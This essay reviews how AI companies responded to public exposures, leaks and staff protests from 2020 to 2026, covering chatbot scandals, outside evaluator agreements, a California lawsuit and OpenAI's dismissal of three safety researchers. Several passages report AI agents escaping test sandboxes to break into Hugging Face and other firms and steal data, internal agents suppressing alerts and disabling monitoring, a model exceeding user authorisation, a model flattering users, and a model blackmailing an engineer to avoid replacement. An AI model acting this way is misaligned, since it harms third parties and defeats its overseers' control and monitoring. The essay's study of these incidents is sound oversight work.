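Fear of embarrassment can also lead a company to suppress warnings. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Gebru not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. The company said the paper didn't meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected it wanted to avoid the discussion. Shevlane wrote that Gebru resigned over the dispute, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google fired her. The review process that kept a biased chatbot out of the news could also block research on why chatbots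 are biased.

The best defence of a delay is that it gives people time to test a system, whatever the company's motive. OpenAI used some of the time to give four outside research groups access to larger versions of GPT-2, so they could study disinformation, use by extremists, bias and the detection of machine-written text. By November 2019 it had not seen the flood of machine-written disinformation it had feared. But in April one of its policy staff had warned that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Most researchers had no access to the larger models, so some built their own copies, which shortened the delay.

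Lee's point about Tay also implies that private testing has limits. OpenAI later released CLIP in stages too, a model that matches images with captions. Its staff had worried about surveillance, but found from the early releases that people were using CLIP to steer image generators. They learned this because outsiders could use part of the system, which is an argument for releasing gradually rather than waiting a long time.

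Google's delay gave it time to test LaMDA, and its limited app may have exposed faults before millions of people saw them. But if Google had been waiting for tests to show that its chatbot was safe, it should have based the launch date on their results. Instead, it shortened its reviews after a competitor's success and, if the Bloomberg report is right, launched Bard over the objections of its risk assessors.

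## Public exposures and how companies responded, 2023 to 2026

A company that launches a system too early can still correct it after outsiders expose a fault. The table lists eight exposures between 2023 and 2026. The third column shows the number of days from the first prominent report to the company's first real concession, which could be a correction, an admission or a promise.

| Exposure | Who exposed it | Days | What changed | Did it last? | What else could explain it |
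|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | Users and a New York Times columnist | 1 | Microsoft capped the length of conversations | Microsoft began raising the cap four days later | Long conversations made the product worse |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Users | About 2 | Google stopped Gemini from drawing people | For six months | The images were often wrong |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing safety documentation, April 2025 | Technology reporters | 13 | Google published a short document | Google later added to it | Google said it had always meant to publish |
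| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | 3 | OpenAI withdrew an update | Yes | The update made the product worse |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Reuters | 0 | Meta deleted passages about children | Yes, and Meta added restrictions | Legal risk |
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 | OpenAI admitted responsibility and later paused some training | Another agent escaped in September | OpenAI's own alarm, government pressure |
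| Anthropic's agents inside three organisations, July 2026 | Anthropic | 9, counted from OpenAI's admission | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins and paused some work | Some of the pauses lasted several weeks | Anthropic's own alarm |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | Politico | 4 | Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it | Its November proposal went further | Changes it was already planning |

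### Five earlier scandals

On 16 February 2023 the New York Times published a conversation in which Bing's new chatbot declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Microsoft also had an engineering reason for the limit, because it had already found that long conversations confused the model. Users disliked the limit, and Microsoft soon relaxed it.

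Google made a larger concession a year later. Users found that Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people, and Google stopped it from drawing people. Google hoped to restore the feature within weeks but took six months, long after most reporters had stopped covering the problem. The delay suggests that Google wanted to fix the fault and not just end the coverage, though relaunching with the same fault would have brought more coverage.

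In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made OpenAI's model flatter users excessively, even when they described terrible plans. Public ridicule led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update after three days. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but protests from users who missed the older model's warmth led the company to restore it for paying customers within days.

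Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters sent it questions and before the story ran on 14 August 2025. A US senator opened an inquiry the next day, and two weeks later Meta announced wider limits on what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. The deletion is better evidence of reputational pressure than the wider limits, because it came before the inquiry.

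Google's response was the weakest. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without safety documentation, although it had promised governments to report publicly on its models. TechCrunch pointed this out on 3 April, and on 16 April Google published a six-page document that several researchers thought had too little detail to be useful. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise.

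### A leaked bill

On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This was a different kind of exposure because it involved no product or injured user. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety.

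Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker and could make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. One lawyer told reporters that evaluators, who would not need a licence, would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

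Anthropic first defended its draft AI safety bill as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). By 20 October it had promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model, in a reply reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He was also willing to reconsider the damage and casualty thresholds but defended making the government prove its case in court.

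No customer had lost anything and nobody had threatened to sue, so the quick concession is fairly clear evidence of reputational pressure. Anthropic had presented itself as the company that wanted strict rules, and it needed the goodwill of legislators and of the people who had believed it. But promising to rewrite a draft is a much smaller concession than withholding a model.

The concession had grown by 30 November, when Amodei proposed that federal law should set minimum requirements and let states pass stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The leak may not fully explain this change. Amodei had argued for slowing AI development in September, a month before the leak, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether it could turn those ideas into law.

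### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

An AI agent is a system that uses other software to carry out long tasks by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find weaknesses in software. The agents left the isolated environment built for the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, as Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. By then Hugging Face was already investigating in public and might have traced the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI would have looked much worse if Hugging Face had named it first, so its admission is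 weak evidence of what it discloses when it expects nobody to find out.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recounted in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The break-ins happened after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. In one case the models had stolen data, and nobody had noticed any of the break-ins at the time.

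Publicity about a rival therefore seems to have led Anthropic to look. Alarm could explain the search equally well, because Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's announcement that its own tests might pose the same danger. But alarm doesn't explain why Anthropic told the public, since it could have warned the three companies privately. It may have hoped for credit for its candor, feared a leak, or thought the public was entitled to know.

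Meta disclosed an incident of its own soon afterwards. Freedman and Hadfield, who both favour independent checks on developers, warned that the public cannot find out what companies choose not to disclose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, later alleged that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by mid-November 2026 but had told his investigators about more than 80.

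If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about only a third of them. The figure of 80 covers losses of control during testing, not 80 successful attacks, though some of the cases were serious. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made its admission about an Australian site only in the wave of disclosures that followed the break-in.

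### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies then stopped some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

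On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another of its agents escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes but that training continued for another two hours until people intervened. Within days OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

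On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

The companies gave up far more with these decisions than Microsoft did with its five-question limit. No court had ordered the decisions, and California did not serve OpenAI with a subpoena until October. Six companies agreed to outside safety checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after both of OpenAI's pauses and the decision on Astra. Neither company was complying with any known order, though either could have been trying to prevent government action.

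That leaves publicity and the companies' own alarm as the main possible explanations. Both could explain the August pauses, because the Hugging Face break-in embarrassed OpenAI and showed that it couldn't contain its own agents. Alarm is the more likely reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since outsiders hadn't seen the test results. But OpenAI may also have feared that a second scandal so soon after the first would damage it more.

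Some developers kept releasing models despite general alarm about agents. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic most recently delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). InfoCom reported that Amodei denied any incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at flagging misuse, and would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

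Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Others thought he was asking for too little, including Representative Greg Casar, who wanted an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The delay fits Amodei's stated convictions, but he announced it in the same essay in which he asked Congress to slow his rivals too, and that request is more persuasive from a company that has already slowed down.

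### Who decides what evaluators may publish

The scandals also led both companies to promise outside evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The companies' terms differ most in who controls the findings.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Control over publication |
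|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR needs no approval, and Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, who can talk only to staff OpenAI selects | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

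Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agreed. But METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

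OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had set out its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It also stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

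The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because OpenAI itself blamed the July break-in mostly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards. If Transluce found the same tendency in another internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public, so any reputational pressure would depend on the committee's members or a leak.

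Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

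That right makes secrecy itself embarrassing, but readers who learn that OpenAI removed some evidence still won't know whether it was protecting a trade secret or its image. Developers have good reason to withhold some information, such as instructions that would help an attacker. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggested letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and recording every redaction and material disagreement. Under that arrangement, a company could correct errors and flag dangerous details, but it could not suppress a finding by disputing the wording.

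The other two agreements are narrower. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

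Still, the new evaluators will get more time than the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The three had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

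OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thought the agreements plausibly met those commitments but fell well short of Altman's pledge, which the announcement didn't mention. So OpenAI may have kept its weaker promise to the government but not the stronger one Altman made to the public soon after the scandal broke. Employee-like access is harder to arrange, and OpenAI has described these agreements as a first phase.

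### California sues

Bonta filed his lawsuit on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the evaluators. The October subpoena might have helped prompt the agreements, but the filing can't have, because Transluce had already announced its agreement. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported his claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI answered that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that California was singling it out over a problem every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

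The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be much larger. But an order to change how OpenAI trains its models would probably worry the company more than the fines.

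In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so statements the company made to protect its reputation could now cost it money in court. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises or make fewer of them.

Public scrutiny may also discourage candour, because a company that sees its disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may publish less next time. Bonta cited a report OpenAI published in October that said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI was already more guarded with investigators than its public reports suggested.

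### Are these cases typical?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that campaigners, journalists and protesting staff have a remarkable record of changing what AI companies do, given how little effort has gone into it. All eight cases in the table ended in some concession, which seems to support him. But the table may leave out exposures that companies ignored, because people tend to forget those.

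Suppose journalists expose 100 faults and companies fix 20 of them. If people remember 16 of the 20 fixed faults but only 4 of the 80 unfixed ones, companies will appear to have fixed 80% of the faults when they actually fixed 20%.

A fairer test would use a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, and the Future of Life Institute's recommendations of July 2025 come close. Of the seven examined earlier, companies had fully followed only one a year later and partly followed three. That rate is much lower than in the famous cases. But recommendations in a scorecard also get far less attention than a chatbot declaring its love to a journalist, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selective memory from that of weaker pressure.

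Case histories leave out some successes too. If Reuters had dropped its story after Meta deleted the passages about children, the public might never have heard about the rules or the correction. Companies may also avoid some faults because they remember what happened to Microsoft or Google.

Researchers could reduce both problems by recording every exposure, including minor ones, when it first appears and checking a year later what the company had done. They would still miss the faults that nobody exposed, including most of OpenAI's losses of control if California's figures are right.

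### Embarrassing faults and dangerous ones

The other criticism of these case histories is that embarrassment makes companies fix what looks bad before what is dangerous. The closest comparison comes from Google, which turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people within about two days, but took 13 days after the first complaints to publish a thin document about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The images were offensive and easy to share, but the missing documentation could have mattered more, because outsiders would have used it to judge whether the model helped people do serious harm. However, Google could switch off a feature faster than it could write a report, so publicity doesn't entirely explain the difference in speed.

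Wiblin saw the same pattern in Anthropic's reply to critics of its bill. The company offered to rewrite the clause about state laws, but not to let states halt dangerous training themselves. Under the draft, a federal court order to stop a model would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin considered the power to stop a reckless company the most important question in AI regulation. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses his concern because it would let states go beyond the federal minimum. It would also let the authorities block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

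The best evidence against the criticism is that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, giving up training time over a danger that most of their customers would never have noticed. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked a company that could make the attack public. Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic corrected nothing for months because nobody noticed.

Outside testers could find such faults before they harm anyone, but only if they see models early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will see at least one of OpenAI's internal models but can't tell the public what it finds there, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic appears to allow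 METR to make its findings public.

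## Staff, leaks and company secrecy

Employees see tests and arguments that no outsider would know to ask about, so much of the evidence that embarrasses AI companies comes from them. They can also quit, and they are hard to replace because few other people can do their jobs.

### Do companies fear losing their staff?

In November 2026 Wiblin argued that campaigners have succeeded partly because managers are scared that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep them and to hire others. He also said that many people in the companies want to do the right thing. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and say why.

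Google's dealings with the Pentagon offer mixed evidence on whether staff protests change company policy. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after a staff petition, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* (2026). In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By then Google had lifted its limits on military AI, and it later signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Perhaps Google expected few of the signatories to leave, or now valued the military work more than the staff it would lose.

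The most forceful staff action so far was in defence of a chief executive, Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. This showed that a united staff can overrule a board. But the employees also owned equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed, and the board members they defeated had been worried about Altman's candour.

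Staff can push a company towards speed in quieter ways too. Rodriguez (2026) pointed out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back a model may lose its best researchers to rivals, as Google did before ChatGPT. Resignations on principle may bring the company some bad press, but they also mean its managers face less opposition from staff. If 30 of a company's 100 safety researchers want slower releases and 20 of those quit, the share who want them falls from 30% to 12.5%.

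### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kelsey Piper reported these terms in Vox on 17 May. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

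Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. On 22 May Vox published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. It also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the share sales that let them turn their equity into cash. A day later OpenAI began telling former staff that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing them from their promise, unless the promise was mutual.

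The reversal took six days, and no court or regulator had ordered it. Wiblin's argument fits this case well, because OpenAI recruits people partly by offering equity, which is worth less if the company can cancel it. But current employees also had their own money to protect. The case shows that staff can win quickly when a company threatens their pay, but it is weaker evidence that they can win when the danger is to strangers.

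In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements with staff had illegally discouraged them from talking to regulators. OpenAI was therefore under legal pressure as well as public criticism when it published its policy on raising concerns later that year.

Google DeepMind's contracts allow a clearer comparison between private and public complaints. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also quit, posted the clause online. Kirsch said he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). After the interview, British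 staff checked their own contracts and dozens joined an internal discussion. On 30 October an executive told them that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left.

Exposure probably explains the promise, since the clause was the same in September as in October. But the promise is an executive's assurance, which does little for staff who worry that the next executive will withdraw it. Google removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new staff but not from existing ones. It said only that it had made this change "recently", so the change may have come before the BBC interview. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and told the Washington Post that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* (2026).

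### Letters and a resignation

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven signers were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to let staff discuss those risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If those channels failed, they wanted companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks. This last request is much harder for a company to accept,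 because an employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition of July 2026, was far larger. Its signatories asked governments for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of the signatures. Signing is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but a company can't dismiss 394 people without doing itself serious damage.

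In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He said he didn't want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. The evaluator METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, published days earlier, had shocked him, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. By mid-September, both Dario Amodei and Altman had endorsed pacing the most advanced research.

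The order of events suggests that staff helped get the idea discussed, though the summer's break-ins might have led Amodei and Altman to it anyway. Agreeing that the whole industry should slow down also doesn't commit any company to slowing down alone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. According to The Standard, Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

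Models such as OpenAI's Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" to see what a model is planning. On 1 September the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

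The investigators suspected that information had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, which the Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the three had mentioned. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes.

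Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), they wrote that they had no motive for the leak because the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. The table lists the reasons they say they heard.

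| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had contacted an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | He had used disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets first | The same |
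| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

Nobody has published evidence that any of the three was the source of the leak, and Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says managers told him.

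Employers have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss individual staff, so OpenAI's silence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI may also have learned from an earlier case to say less. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal. He also claimed he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi thought that telling Aschenbrenner the specific charge had let him make OpenAI look worse.

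Some facts suggest that OpenAI was not purging critics in general. Hundreds of its other employees had signed the same petition as Wang, and there are no reports that the company dismissed them for it. In November it also signed a new agreement with METR, although the three had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end that work. But the people it fired were central to its contact with outside safety groups, and it gave them different reasons in simultaneous meetings. Balesni believes they were dismissed for putting safety first, though he also wrote on X that part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (2026). A copy of the rules on outside contact as they stood in August would be more useful than further statements from either side.

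Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may discourage its remaining staff from talking to outsiders or raising concerns. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to do either. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI's employees said nothing publicly about the case, which is consistent with his account. The company's lawyers may also have told them not to comment. Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI depend on interviews with staff, who will tell them less if they are nervous.

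### When scrutiny produces secrecy

The leak inquiry is an example of exposure making a company guard its information more closely. OpenAI had reacted to leaks in this way before, in early 2024, when it advertised for an "insider risk investigator", as Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* (2024) noted. A few months earlier, the press had run many inside stories about the fight over Altman's dismissal.

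A company can also avoid embarrassment by not publishing its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former staff thought it had become reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. The embargo has an obvious commercial purpose, since competitors read the papers, but holding back unflattering comparisons also protects the company's image.

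Disclosing a model's faults can bring a developer bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, in a test with a fictional scenario. Many headlines treated this as a defect of Claude in particular. The following month Anthropic published tests in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also chose blackmail in most runs of a similar scenario. A rival that had seen the same behaviour and not disclosed it would have avoided the first round of stories.

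*Meta's $16 billion scam economy* (Wiblin) discusses leaked documents suggesting that Meta altered its public library of adverts so that regulators searching it wouldn't find scam adverts. The case isn't about AI models, but a developer could similarly clean up whatever it knows its watchdogs check.

Companies can also put legal pressure on watchdog groups. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the dispute then made it practically impossible for his group to get insurance.

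OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Litigants routinely request that kind of information, but several of the groups had taken no part in the case, and messages about a state bill have little obvious connection with a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. Answering a subpoena also costs a group of two or three people far more, in proportion, than sending it costs OpenAI. Calvin's public account brought OpenAI much criticism, including from Joshua Achiam, a senior employee, who wrote that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

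### Good reasons for keeping secrets

Developers also need to protect some information, including model weights and customers' data, from people other than their critics. The Free Press Journal reported that weeks before the three dismissals, police had arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, so its security staff had reason to worry.

Model designs are the hardest case. Even under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the most generous so far, employees are not supposed to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks. A leaked design can also make the industry less safe, because rivals who learn that a less readable model performs better may build one too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about a race to build such models after the story on Astra. But outsiders who know nothing about a model's design can't warn that people are losing the ability to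 monitor it.

In OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, managers wanted to keep METR away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would see too little. Both concerns were legitimate. A written rule on what staff may share, and through which app, would have protected the company's secrets without leaving Korbak to guess what he could share. The three asked for such a rule in their letter.

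### What the law protects

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report to an authority, and less so those who talk to journalists or campaigners. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover disclosures to the press or employees in other roles.

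The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of legal duty, a danger to health and safety or another listed failure. A DeepMind employee who thinks Google is developing AI too fast may have no information that tends to show any of these.

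US federal law has rules for people who report securities fraud and certain other offences, but they were not written for someone who thinks a lawful training run is dangerous. The three OpenAI researchers might fall outside these rules even if their account is entirely true. They did not say in their letter that they had reported a danger to a government, and discussing an industry agreement with a researcher at another organisation is not obviously a protected disclosure. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

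### What insiders can prove

Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) pointed out that an employee who criticises a company isn't necessarily impartial. Critics may misjudge a risk, know only part of the business, or disagree with a decision the company was entitled to make. Current employees have equity and careers to protect, which gives them reasons to play down dangers, while former employees may be angry or work for a competitor.

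Insiders are most convincing about things that left a record. When Altman said he hadn't known about the clause on equity, Vox could answer with a signed document. Balesni, by contrast, has no test result that establishes his estimate that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and colleagues who saw the same models may have reached quite different figures. His estimate is still useful to the public as evidence that someone close to the work is very worried. The 1,386 signatures show that he is far from alone, but they don't make the estimate more accurate if most of the signatories have read the same arguments.

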